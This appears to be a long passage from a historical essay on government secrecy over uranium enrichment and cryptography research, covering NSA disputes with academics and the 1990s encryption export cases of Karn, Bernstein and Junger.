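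The secret American program eventually produced very capable machines. Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units, which reflect the effort needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to a given purity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Energy Department's centrifuges ran reliably at about 200 units a year each, and an advanced version exceeded 300. Urenco's machines had started at one unit or less and were approaching 100 by 2004. These figures don't include the cost of each machine, so they do not show that American enrichment would have been cheaper. But they make it hard to argue that secrecy kept American engineers from mastering the technology.

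In 1985 the Energy Department cancelled the centrifuge plant it was building at Portsmouth, Ohio, and put its money into a laser process that never reached commercial use. USEC, the company that took over the government's enrichment business, later went back to the department's centrifuge design. More recently, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the uranium industry, the government awarded about $150 million to demonstrate enrichment with just 16 centrifuges at the Ohio site. Europe's lead is therefore due more to American investment decisions than to classification. Excluding private firms probably made those decisions more damaging, because a company that had invested its own money in centrifuges might have kept developing them after the government stopped.

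### Whether secrecy slowed the spread

Kemp's history of centrifuge programs is the strongest evidence that secrecy failed. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he examined 21 programs and found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with what he considered minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He found support in formerly secret American and British government studies.

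This is good evidence that countries can build a basic centrifuge even when better designs are secret. It is weaker evidence on whether earlier secrecy could have worked, because Zippe's Virginia reports had been available for years by the 1970s. If the United States had classified them in 1958, later teams might have had to find the fixes themselves. Those fixes relied on old engineering ideas, so the extra delay would probably have been short, though no one can test this now.

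Pakistan's program is the main evidence that centrifuges are not easy to build from public information. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands, and his organization later supplied equipment and designs to Iran. Wood and colleagues trace the spread of centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If public information made centrifuges easy to build, so many of the most worrying programs would probably not trace back to one theft.

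Stolen designs may have saved these countries less time than this history suggests. Burr notes that Pakistan had other sources of information and that A. Q. Khan still needed secret purchasing networks to get equipment. The historian Feroz Khan believes that Pakistani help gave Iran a head start, but Kemp thinks Iran could have made better progress with the simpler type of machine that Zippe had promoted. If Kemp is right, the stolen designs may have slowed Iran down by steering it toward harder machines.

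Kemp also studied North Korea's program and, according to MIT News, found evidence in public sources that the country may have learned to make centrifuges and other enrichment equipment itself, despite efforts to block its imports. That is a problem for export controls, but the evidence does not establish how much North Korea would have achieved without foreign designs.

Supporters of secrecy have usually claimed only that it delays proliferation. McCone expected the controls to hold "for a while." The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study*, which a contractor completed in 1992, concluded that classification could delay but not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The study still recommended protecting information that would significantly help a country develop its first weapon.

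The early forecasts offer a rough test of this claim. On Union Carbide's timetable, a country such as Brazil could have built a bomb using centrifuges by about 1967, several years before Khan's theft. This gap does not necessarily show a delay, because Union Carbide was estimating what countries could do if they tried, and few were trying. The 1992 study itself attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly to political decisions by countries that had the technical ability to build them.

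Secrecy probably delayed access to the most efficient centrifuges more than to basic ones. An Atomic Energy Commission task force reached a similar view in about January 1967. The task force supported the existing restrictions because the Commission's advanced technology could speed up a weapons program, but it could not rule out "significant progress" by a country using only unclassified information.

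### SILEX

The Australian company Silex Systems developed a laser process called SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. On June 26, 2001, the Energy Secretary determined that certain privately created information about the process was Restricted Data. Quist identifies this as the first such decision under the Energy Department's 1998 rules.

The SILEX decision was more limited than the Commission's request to the four centrifuge companies. It covered certain information about one process, and private development continued. Companies could still hope to profit from SILEX, but outside physicists could not see the secret data they needed to judge how easily another country might use it.

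This became a problem when the developers sought a license for a plant. In 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the risk of weapons proliferation when licensing enrichment plants. Critics of SILEX worried that a laser plant might be smaller and harder to detect than a centrifuge plant. The commission licensed a SILEX plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, in 2012 and rejected the petition in 2013.

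The Wilmington plant was never built. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began reviewing an application for a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, from Global Laser Enrichment, which is now developing SILEX. As of 2026, no one was yet using SILEX to enrich uranium commercially. This slow progress is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy, since a new enrichment method also needs customers and a great deal of money.

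### Laser research and medical isotopes

There is little evidence that these controls harmed open research in laser spectroscopy (the use of lasers to study how matter absorbs and emits light) or the supply of isotopes for medicine. In 1976, however, the Energy Department's predecessor sent the Patent Office a list of inventions whose patent applications it wanted to see. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the list included lasers of any power with a use in isotope separation, as well as equipment and methods that used radioactive sources in medicine, pest control and food processing.

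Officials rarely turned this interest into secrecy for inventions outside the nuclear field. In 1980 Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, told the committee that staff could recall the department or its predecessors sponsoring only one secrecy order in 14 years on a private invention containing no Restricted Data. The order concerned nuclear power in space. The department had not indexed the files, so Fygi relied on the staff's memory, and they may have forgotten some cases.

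In 1980 the department was also sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications that did contain Restricted Data. Such orders lasted 11 years on average. An order on an enrichment laser could have delayed medical or scientific uses of the same laser for that long, but Fygi's account contains no evidence of such a case.

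## The National Security Agency and academic cryptographers, 1975 to 1989

The government could restrict nuclear research through its control of uranium and expensive plants, and through a law that made results secret from the moment they were created. It had no such control over academic cryptography, which a mathematician could do with paper and a computer. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. The NSA had dominated American cryptography since 1952 mainly because hardly anyone outside the government worked on it. In the mid-1970s more people outside the government took it up, and the agency tried several ways to regain some control.

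### How strangers can share a secret

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared key, a secret number that determines how a cipher scrambles text. Governments could send keys by courier, but a bank with thousands of customers could not easily do so. Public-key cryptography removes this step by giving each person two related keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

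Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, along with a method for two strangers to agree on a key in public. They openly choose a prime number *p* and another number *g*. One person picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder left when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other picks *b* and sends the remainder for *gᵇ*. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, and both arrive at

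*gᵃᵇ* mod *p*

where "mod" means the remainder after division. If *p* is 23 and *g* is 5, secrets of 6 and 15 produce the public numbers 8 and 19, and both people end up with 2. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but needs one of the secrets to find the 2. That is easy with numbers this small, but it was beyond any computer of the time when the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a full public-key cipher whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. After *Scientific American* described it that August, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

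The new field attracted academics partly because it raised questions they already cared about, such as what makes a computation hard. It also had an obvious use in protecting electronic bank transfers. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites an estimate that American banks were moving some $400 billion a day by computer.

### The agency and the National Science Foundation

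The first dispute began in June 1975, when a researcher who worked with the NSA and had a grant from the National Science Foundation, a major government funder of basic research, told a foundation official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official, Fred Weingarten, held up new grants in the field while he asked the foundation's lawyers. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law, and neither could the NSA's legal office. Pierce describes the episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop all the foundation's cryptography grants, but the memos that the House committee collected don't establish that the NSA was behind the claim.

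In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten said the lawyers had found no directive covering research. He agreed to let the agency review grant proposals but refused to accept secret objections. An NSA official then thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. Weingarten's superior said he had not agreed to do so.

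Reviewing proposals gave the agency limited control. It had already reviewed and approved the proposal for the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat." The reviewers were among the world's best cryptographers and had strong reason to look for threats. If they could not foresee a project's most important application, reviewers in other fields would probably struggle too.

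### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the institute and its authors might be violating arms export rules, which covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Even a talk to foreigners in the United States could count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

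Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish, but noted that Meyer evidently disagreed. Hellman recalled the lawyer adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig at first wanted to present their own papers. After talking to their families, they instead stood on stage in October while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

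Pierce writes that the letter "sent a chill through the conference," but the evidence of a lasting effect is weak because the talks went ahead and press coverage made the subject better known. The students did lose a chance to present their own work. A student without a tenured professor to step in might have withdrawn the paper.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed privately. The NSA's director disagreed, and no court had settled the question. The opinion stayed private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, so for nearly two years researchers worried about rules that the department had already judged invalid. In February 1980 the State Department said that the rules did not cover basic theory but did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced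 cryptologic application," which describes almost any new cipher worth publishing. The House committee called export controls a "vague but constant threat" to the field. The main legal fights over them came in the 1990s.

### Two secrecy orders in 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with help from a National Science Foundation grant, and a university foundation applied to patent it. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. He first heard about it by telephone, while students waiting in his office listened. The government wanted the names of everyone to whom he had sent his technical report, but his department might already have sent copies to anyone who asked. Davida worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work.

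At about the same time, the agency obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his co-inventors, who hoped to sell it as a cheap way to keep telephone and radio calls private. NSA reviewers disagreed about whether the device was a threat. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director since the summer of 1977, approved the order himself because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. After protests and news coverage, the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

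Inman blamed the Davida order on a mid-level employee and acknowledged that the material had already appeared in open publications. He also said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had published in a journal. This was legally correct, but it means the orders could not stop anyone willing to give up a patent from publishing. The House committee refused to excuse the Davida order as a blunder because the law makes the head of the agency responsible. It commended the agency for making a panel of senior staff approve future requests and for reducing its orders to seven, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

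### What the agency feared

In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a public speech. He described two dangers. Foreign governments might learn from open research that their ciphers were weak and replace them with ones the agency could not break. Academics might also discover and publish principles that protected American messages. The second danger could last for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that some American code equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030.

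The intelligence at risk was valuable. Pierce recounts that American code-breakers gave the Navy a decisive advantage at the Battle of Midway in 1942, and that the NSA read Soviet negotiating positions during the arms talks of 1972. Such sources are easy to lose, since a government that suspects a weakness can change its ciphers. Inman told Congress that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication in the United States caused the country to lose vital information. He could not describe them in public, and he did not say that academic cryptographers were responsible for any of them.

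Inman proposed milder controls than those in the Atomic Energy Act. They would cover only a "central core" of critical information, and the government would have to prove its case to a court and compensate anyone who lost money. Inman said that halting private research altogether would be a disservice to everyone. But the NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival," because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.

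Hellman argued that other countries could build strong ciphers anyway, and that the United States, as the most computerized nation, had the most to lose from weak ones. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could break only 4% of the traffic it intercepted. Kahn was guessing from outside the agency, and even 4% might include the most valuable messages.

Inman's later views support Hellman. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that strong encryption had spread much more slowly than he expected, so the agency lost less than he had feared. He said that if he could choose again, he would ask how quickly academics could get encryption into use to protect companies' information. This is fairly strong evidence because Inman knew the secret record and was conceding a point against himself. But the slow spread of encryption also slightly weakens the case against controls, because if few people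 used strong encryption in the 1980s, a delay of some years would have harmed few people. Hellman had regrets too, and said that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

### Adleman's grant

In August 1980 a National Science Foundation official telephoned Leonard Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter." The next day Inman called and explained that the NSA itself wanted to fund the research. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his results, or cut off his funding if he objected.

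Inman told *Science* that Adleman's proposal had simply looked like a good first project for a new funding program. According to Wallerstein, however, the agency had decided that publishing the likely results of Adleman's proposal and another by Rivest would seriously harm national security. Adleman's fear of classification was therefore reasonable.

The foundation approved his grant in December, about four months after the first call. It required him to report any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording, and Rivest did not receive his grant until September 1981, after the two sides agreed on a different version. It's unclear how much of the delay the dispute caused, since Rivest had mistakenly applied a year early. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996)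 lists review clauses among the practices that provoked conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

After the Davida affair, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up a group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The general counsel asked the others to accept on faith that publication could sometimes endanger the country, and none of them obtained a security clearance to check. In May 1980 the group voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether to recommend it. The House committee complained that fall that the public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules.

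The group eventually rejected compulsory review, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its final proposal, available to computer scientists in Denning (1981), *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, was a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

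Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research in cryptography could not be separated from its applications, because a programmer could quickly turn a published procedure into a working cipher. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By the fall of 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers under the system, a good share for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how the agency and the authors resolved these cases. He does not say whether the authors changed anything, so probably no more than two papers were altered.

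These figures suggest that review placed little burden on authors, but it may also have done little to protect sensitive results. MIT, for example, sent its papers to the NSA and to outside colleagues at the same time, so a dangerous result would already have been circulating by the time the NSA reviewed it. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Pierce declared the system a failure by 1984, though Inman remembered it lasting about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

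Informal pressure stopped more papers than the review system is known to have stopped. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House committee in 1980 about three cases. A Bell Labs researcher withdrew an accepted paper on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from the NSA. Scientists at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, dropped a paper on prime numbers after someone pressed their superiors. Deavours shelved 100 pages on how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma machine before the Second World War, after the agency took three months to reply and said only that publication "would hurt us." The old methods may still have worked against some country's machines. Deavours was willing to cooperate but never got what he called a decent reason.

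By the late 1980s, government attempts to suppress cryptography research could fail almost at once. In early 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret used to prove it. Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented the method. They were not American and had already presented the work at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Merkle on ciphers designed to run quickly in software. Xerox agreed, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

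### Two discoveries first made in secret

Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the ideas from public researchers were really new, because the government or its collaborators had usually examined them years earlier. The House committee replied that the claim was virtually impossible to check. Inman's claim was broadly right about public-key cryptography. James Ellis of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out by 1970 that secret communication without a shared key was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method much like RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found one much like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. GCHQ did not reveal this work until 1997.

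The British were therefore two to four years ahead, but they made little use of the lead. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and an intelligence service that already had couriers probably felt less need for the new methods than a bank did. The Stanford researchers were thinking about computer networks that would connect strangers. When Inman visited California to ask why they cared about cryptography, he learned of a commercial need that his agency had not yet noticed. Because the British work was secret, the Americans had to invent the methods again, and the British inventors waited more than twenty years for public credit.

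Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, is a better example of what a secret group can gain. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that appear more often than they would by chance, which reveal information about the key. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), wrote in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990.

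Public hints of this appeared much earlier. At a National Bureau of Standards workshop in September 1976, shortly before DES became a federal standard, critics asked why the cipher's substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another, were not random. A designer answered that security required nonrandom tables, and that IBM's criteria had turned out to match some that were classified.

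The arrangement protected DES users from an attack they did not know about and let the NSA keep a powerful tool for about 16 years. Other designers did not know they had to defend against the attack, and Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL, a cipher that Japanese engineers had published in 1987. The secrecy may have benefited the agency, but it left companies and individuals who relied on weaker ciphers vulnerable.

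Secrecy also made the standard hard to trust, because outsiders who could not see the design rules could not tell which of the NSA's contributions had helped them. The tables were unusually strong, though critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The critics were right to worry about the key. According to the NSA's own history, the agency tried to get IBM to shorten it from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every 56-bit key had 1/256 as many to test as with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman called the charge of tampering "totally false," a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading at best.

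Computer security researchers now widely believe that open scrutiny makes systems safer, a view that Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) set out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. The history of DES supports this only in part, because a closed group fixed the cipher after finding the attack, long before open researchers discovered it. However, the open field was tiny in the 1970s, and the NSA had far more people and money.

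### Growth under pressure

Academic cryptography grew quickly throughout these disputes. In August 1981, a few months after the Study Group finished its work, researchers met in Santa Barbara for the first CRYPTO conference. The program listed in dblp's *1st CRYPTO 1981* includes papers by Shamir and Hellman. A 1981 study published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that civilian cryptography was progressing "despite policy restrictions." In March 1994, a writer in the NSA's internal magazine, *CRYPTOLOG 126*, described the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency.

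This growth doesn't prove that the pressure was harmless, but the documented delays were short: about two months for Davida, six for Nicolai and four for Adleman. Some of the pressure helped the people it targeted. Inman said the secrecy order had been good advertising for Nicolai's scrambler, and Hellman found that the press was on the researchers' side.

Less visible harm to research is harder to rule out. According to the NSA's history, the Office of Naval Research promised Inman that it would coordinate its grants with the agency. Funding agencies often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal, so an applicant who lost funding this way might never have known. Some students may also have chosen safer subjects after reading about Meyer's letter. Even so, the NSA probably slowed open research only slightly before 1990. It had more influence over which ciphers people could use, through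 the length of the DES key and the export rules on finished products.

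## Encryption export rules in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American law put encryption software on the same list as tanks and body armor. The arms export rules that had worried Hellman's students in 1977 were still in force, and they mattered much more once anyone could send a program abroad by posting it on the Internet.

### The munitions list and the 40-bit line

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles," which the State Department puts on the U.S. Munitions List. In the 1990s the list covered any software that could keep information secret. According to *Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 cryptography report, exporters needed the State Department's approval. The department could take as long as it liked to decide and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review its decision.

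The Commerce Department ran a less strict system for goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, and it usually reviewed a product only once. Software companies therefore wanted the State Department to transfer their products to Commerce. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering qualified for transfer automatically, as did products with encryption of any strength built solely for bank transactions.

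Most other software could come off the munitions list by using a short key. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs qualified if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The State Department sent the manufacturer test data and a key, and checked that the program encrypted the data correctly. Even then, usually only the finished program moved to Commerce Department control, while the source code, the text that programmers write and read, generally stayed on the munitions list.

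A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values. A computer that tests *r* keys per second can therefore try them all in

*T* = 2ᵏ / *r* seconds

and on average finds the right one in half that time. For 40 bits there are 1,099,511,627,776 keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 graphics computer. A full search at that speed takes about 15 days, and the student found the key in eight. The summer before, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French computer science institute, had also needed eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Doligez's target was a message sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode, with an invented name and address.

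Every added bit doubles the work, so the same graphics computer would have needed these times to try every key:

| Key length | Time for a full search |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 31 days |
| 56 bits | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²⁵ years |

These times make the encryption in the middle rows look more secure than it is, because an attacker can buy many computers or build special ones. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a custom machine that cost less than $250,000.

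The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the 40-bit key limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many people outside the government suspected that the NSA allowed a cipher to be exported only if the agency could easily break it. The council pointed out that, if this was true, the agency and the companies could never agree on an acceptable strength.

Exportable programs also had to use numbers of at most 512 bits in the public-key step, in which two computers agree on a secret key. This limit gave less protection than a comparison with 40 bits suggests, because an attacker does not have to try every possibility. Breaking RSA, for example, only requires factoring the number, and mathematicians keep finding faster ways to factor. Both limits ended up in the software that web browsers and servers used to communicate.

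### Why the research exemption did not cover code

Academic cryptographers had some reason to think these rules were not meant for them. In a 1985 directive, the White House had promised to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and told agencies to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189, followed a 1982 National Academies report.

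But the directive covered only federally funded research, and it ruled out other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The loophole is probably the phrase about statutes. The Arms Export Control Act is a statute, so the directive left cryptographers as exposed to it as before.

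The arms export rules exempted published information, but the State Department held that the exemption covered only "technical data," meaning knowledge of how to make or use a defense article. It considered encryption software a defense article in itself. A cryptographer could therefore publish a theorem freely but might need an arms license to publish a program that used it.

Commerce Department rules kept this distinction when they replaced the arms rules for civilian encryption at the end of 1996. They exempted most software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research, was educational or was already on sale abroad, but they did not exempt encryption software. Putting encryption software on the Internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Under the deemed export rule, so did letting a foreign colleague look at it inside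 the United States.

### Karn's book and disk

Export rules could draw a strange distinction between source code in print and the same code on a disk. In February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

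Karn appealed twice. In June 1995, fifteen months after his request, the State Department (1995) gave its final reasons for restricting the disk. It said that the disk could "function to encrypt communications" and did not merely explain how encryption works, and that a user could easily turn the text files into a working program. The department still did not restrict the book, even though anyone who could type could make the same disk from it.

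The decision had some logic, although cryptographers made fun of it. According to the National Research Council, officials did not expect any single barrier to stop an adversary, but typing in pages of code added work and a chance of mistakes. Officials also worried that releasing Schneier's disk would make it harder to refuse similar software. The council thought the rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials pushed them this far. The decision delayed an adversary by the time it takes to type one part of a textbook, and whoever typed it could share the result with everyone else.

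In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) dismissed Karn's challenge to the disk's place on the munitions list because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on it. On free speech, Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected source code but still ruled for the government. He reasoned that officials were restricting the disk because it could encrypt messages, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a rule needs only to serve an important interest without restricting speech more than necessary. Karn argued that the rule served no purpose because the code was available abroad, but Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

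### Bernstein's four pages

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he designed a cipher called Snuffle. It relied on a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly work backward from. The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into a cipher, and Snuffle showed how. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything as written.

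Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a mathematical paper on Snuffle, its source code, and a set of instructions in English. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said that it had not meant to restrict the paper, but it still required a license for the code and the English instructions.

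In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She therefore found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, which the government can justify only with strict safeguards. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must have quick access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of going to court and proving its case. The Commerce rules set a 90-day limit, but it did not apply if officials referred an application to the president, and the rules allowed no judicial review.

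Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to teach and discuss ideas, but argued that most people who export encryption code want to use it to hide messages and have no interest in reading the code. He therefore thought the rules regulated a tool, and that Bernstein should have challenged only how they applied to him. Nelson was probably right about most users, but a license requirement with no deadline still burdens the few who publish for other researchers, no matter how many others only want the software.

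Richey and Fletcher were both willing to treat code as speech, but they reached opposite results because Richey focused on why the government was restricting the disk and Fletcher on how much power the licensing system gave officials. Under Fletcher's approach, rules with firm deadlines and access to a court might have survived. She stressed that the holding was narrow and did not treat all software as expression.

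The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its export rules before the rehearing.

### Junger's course

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. The ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers represented him, says in its case summary, *Junger v. Daley*, that he also worried he might not be allowed to accept foreign students into the class.

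In June 1997 Junger asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. Three weeks later the department ruled that four of his five programs needed an export license. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without one, but would need a license to export an electronic copy of the book if it contained the controlled code. Junger never applied for a license and challenged the rules in court. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional and is rarely used to communicate.

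An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The American Civil Liberties Union called this the first such ruling by a federal appeals court, but Politech (2000), a mailing list on technology and politics, pointed out that the Bernstein court had ruled the same way a year earlier. Of the two rulings, only Junger's was still in force.

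Martin also wrote that national security can outweigh protected speech. The government would have to prove that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it, and the evidence before the court did not settle either point. He sent the case back to the district judge to consider under the new, looser rules.

No appeals court therefore decided whether the government may require a license for dangerous source code if it follows proper procedures. The three cases also did not settle the questions that mattered most in a classroom. Karn had challenged the rules on technical data, which governed lectures and conversations, but Richey found that he had no right to do so because the State Department had not applied them to him. Martin's ruling covered Junger's website but not whom he could teach.

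### Effects on teaching and research

In 1996, the only explanation of the rules that the National Research Council knew of was one the State Department had issued in 1980. According to that explanation, the rules covered advanced algorithms and required prior approval for academic talks and informal discussions that disclosed technical data on cryptography to foreigners. The council found that professors, companies and private citizens often did not know whether they could lawfully teach a course that included foreign graduate students, or discuss cryptography with a foreigner in the room.

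The government seldom enforced these rules. The council concluded that they did not generally cause problems for teaching, though people might break them unknowingly. One group of companies told the council that the rules on technical data affected whom they could hire much more than they affected universities, which had some protection from the tradition of academic freedom. The rules therefore probably threatened foreign students' job prospects more than their studies.

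The known harm to academics consists mostly of individual cases. Bernstein spent years in what Fletcher called a "protracted and unproductive" correspondence and then in court over a few pages of code. Junger swore that the arms rules had led him to censor his own publications. The State Department found that another witness in Bernstein's case had violated the rules by posting an encryption program online. These witnesses had chosen to support a lawsuit against the rules, so their experience may not have been typical. But the American Association of University Professors considered the threat to scholarship serious enough to file a brief for Junger.

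Fletcher wrote that there was "ample evidence" of cryptographers censoring themselves. The only source she quoted for this was a passage in the National Research Council's report about companies that kept quiet about their unhappiness with the licensing system because they would need licenses in the future. The passage is good evidence that firms feared the officials, but it does not show that scientists withheld results.

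The evidence that export rules disrupted conferences is even weaker. Bernstein wanted to discuss Snuffle at open meetings but believed he could not legally do so, and legal scholars argued that the rules could keep conference organizers from inviting foreigners. These accounts describe what the rules threatened but do not establish how many talks people cancelled. The annual CRYPTO conference in Santa Barbara continued throughout the decade with many foreign speakers.

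The best-documented damage to shared academic software involved Kerberos, a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for checking the identity of users on a network. Software for checking identities was supposed to be exempt from export controls, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all of the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. The National Research Council concluded that controls on encryption used for secrecy had held back a tool meant for checking identities. As far as the council knew, nobody had asked the government whether a version without message encryption would be exempt. The distributors may have removed more than the law required, as usually happens when rules have a chilling effect.

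The case of Philip Zimmermann, a software developer and not an academic, frightened many programmers. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it to an Internet discussion group. By 1993 he was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed without charges in January 1996. The investigation did little to contain PGP, which meanwhile became one of the most widely used programs of its kind.

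### Effects on industry

The rules affected companies more directly than universities, because companies sold finished products and made about half their sales abroad. Making two versions of a program was not very hard, but marketing and supporting both was expensive, so many companies sold a single weak version everywhere. As a result, Americans often got weak encryption even though they could legally use any strength. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops but offered a weaker one for download, which far more Americans used. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide, with 40-bit encryption. Buyers in the United States could replace it with something stronger, but the council expected that many never would.

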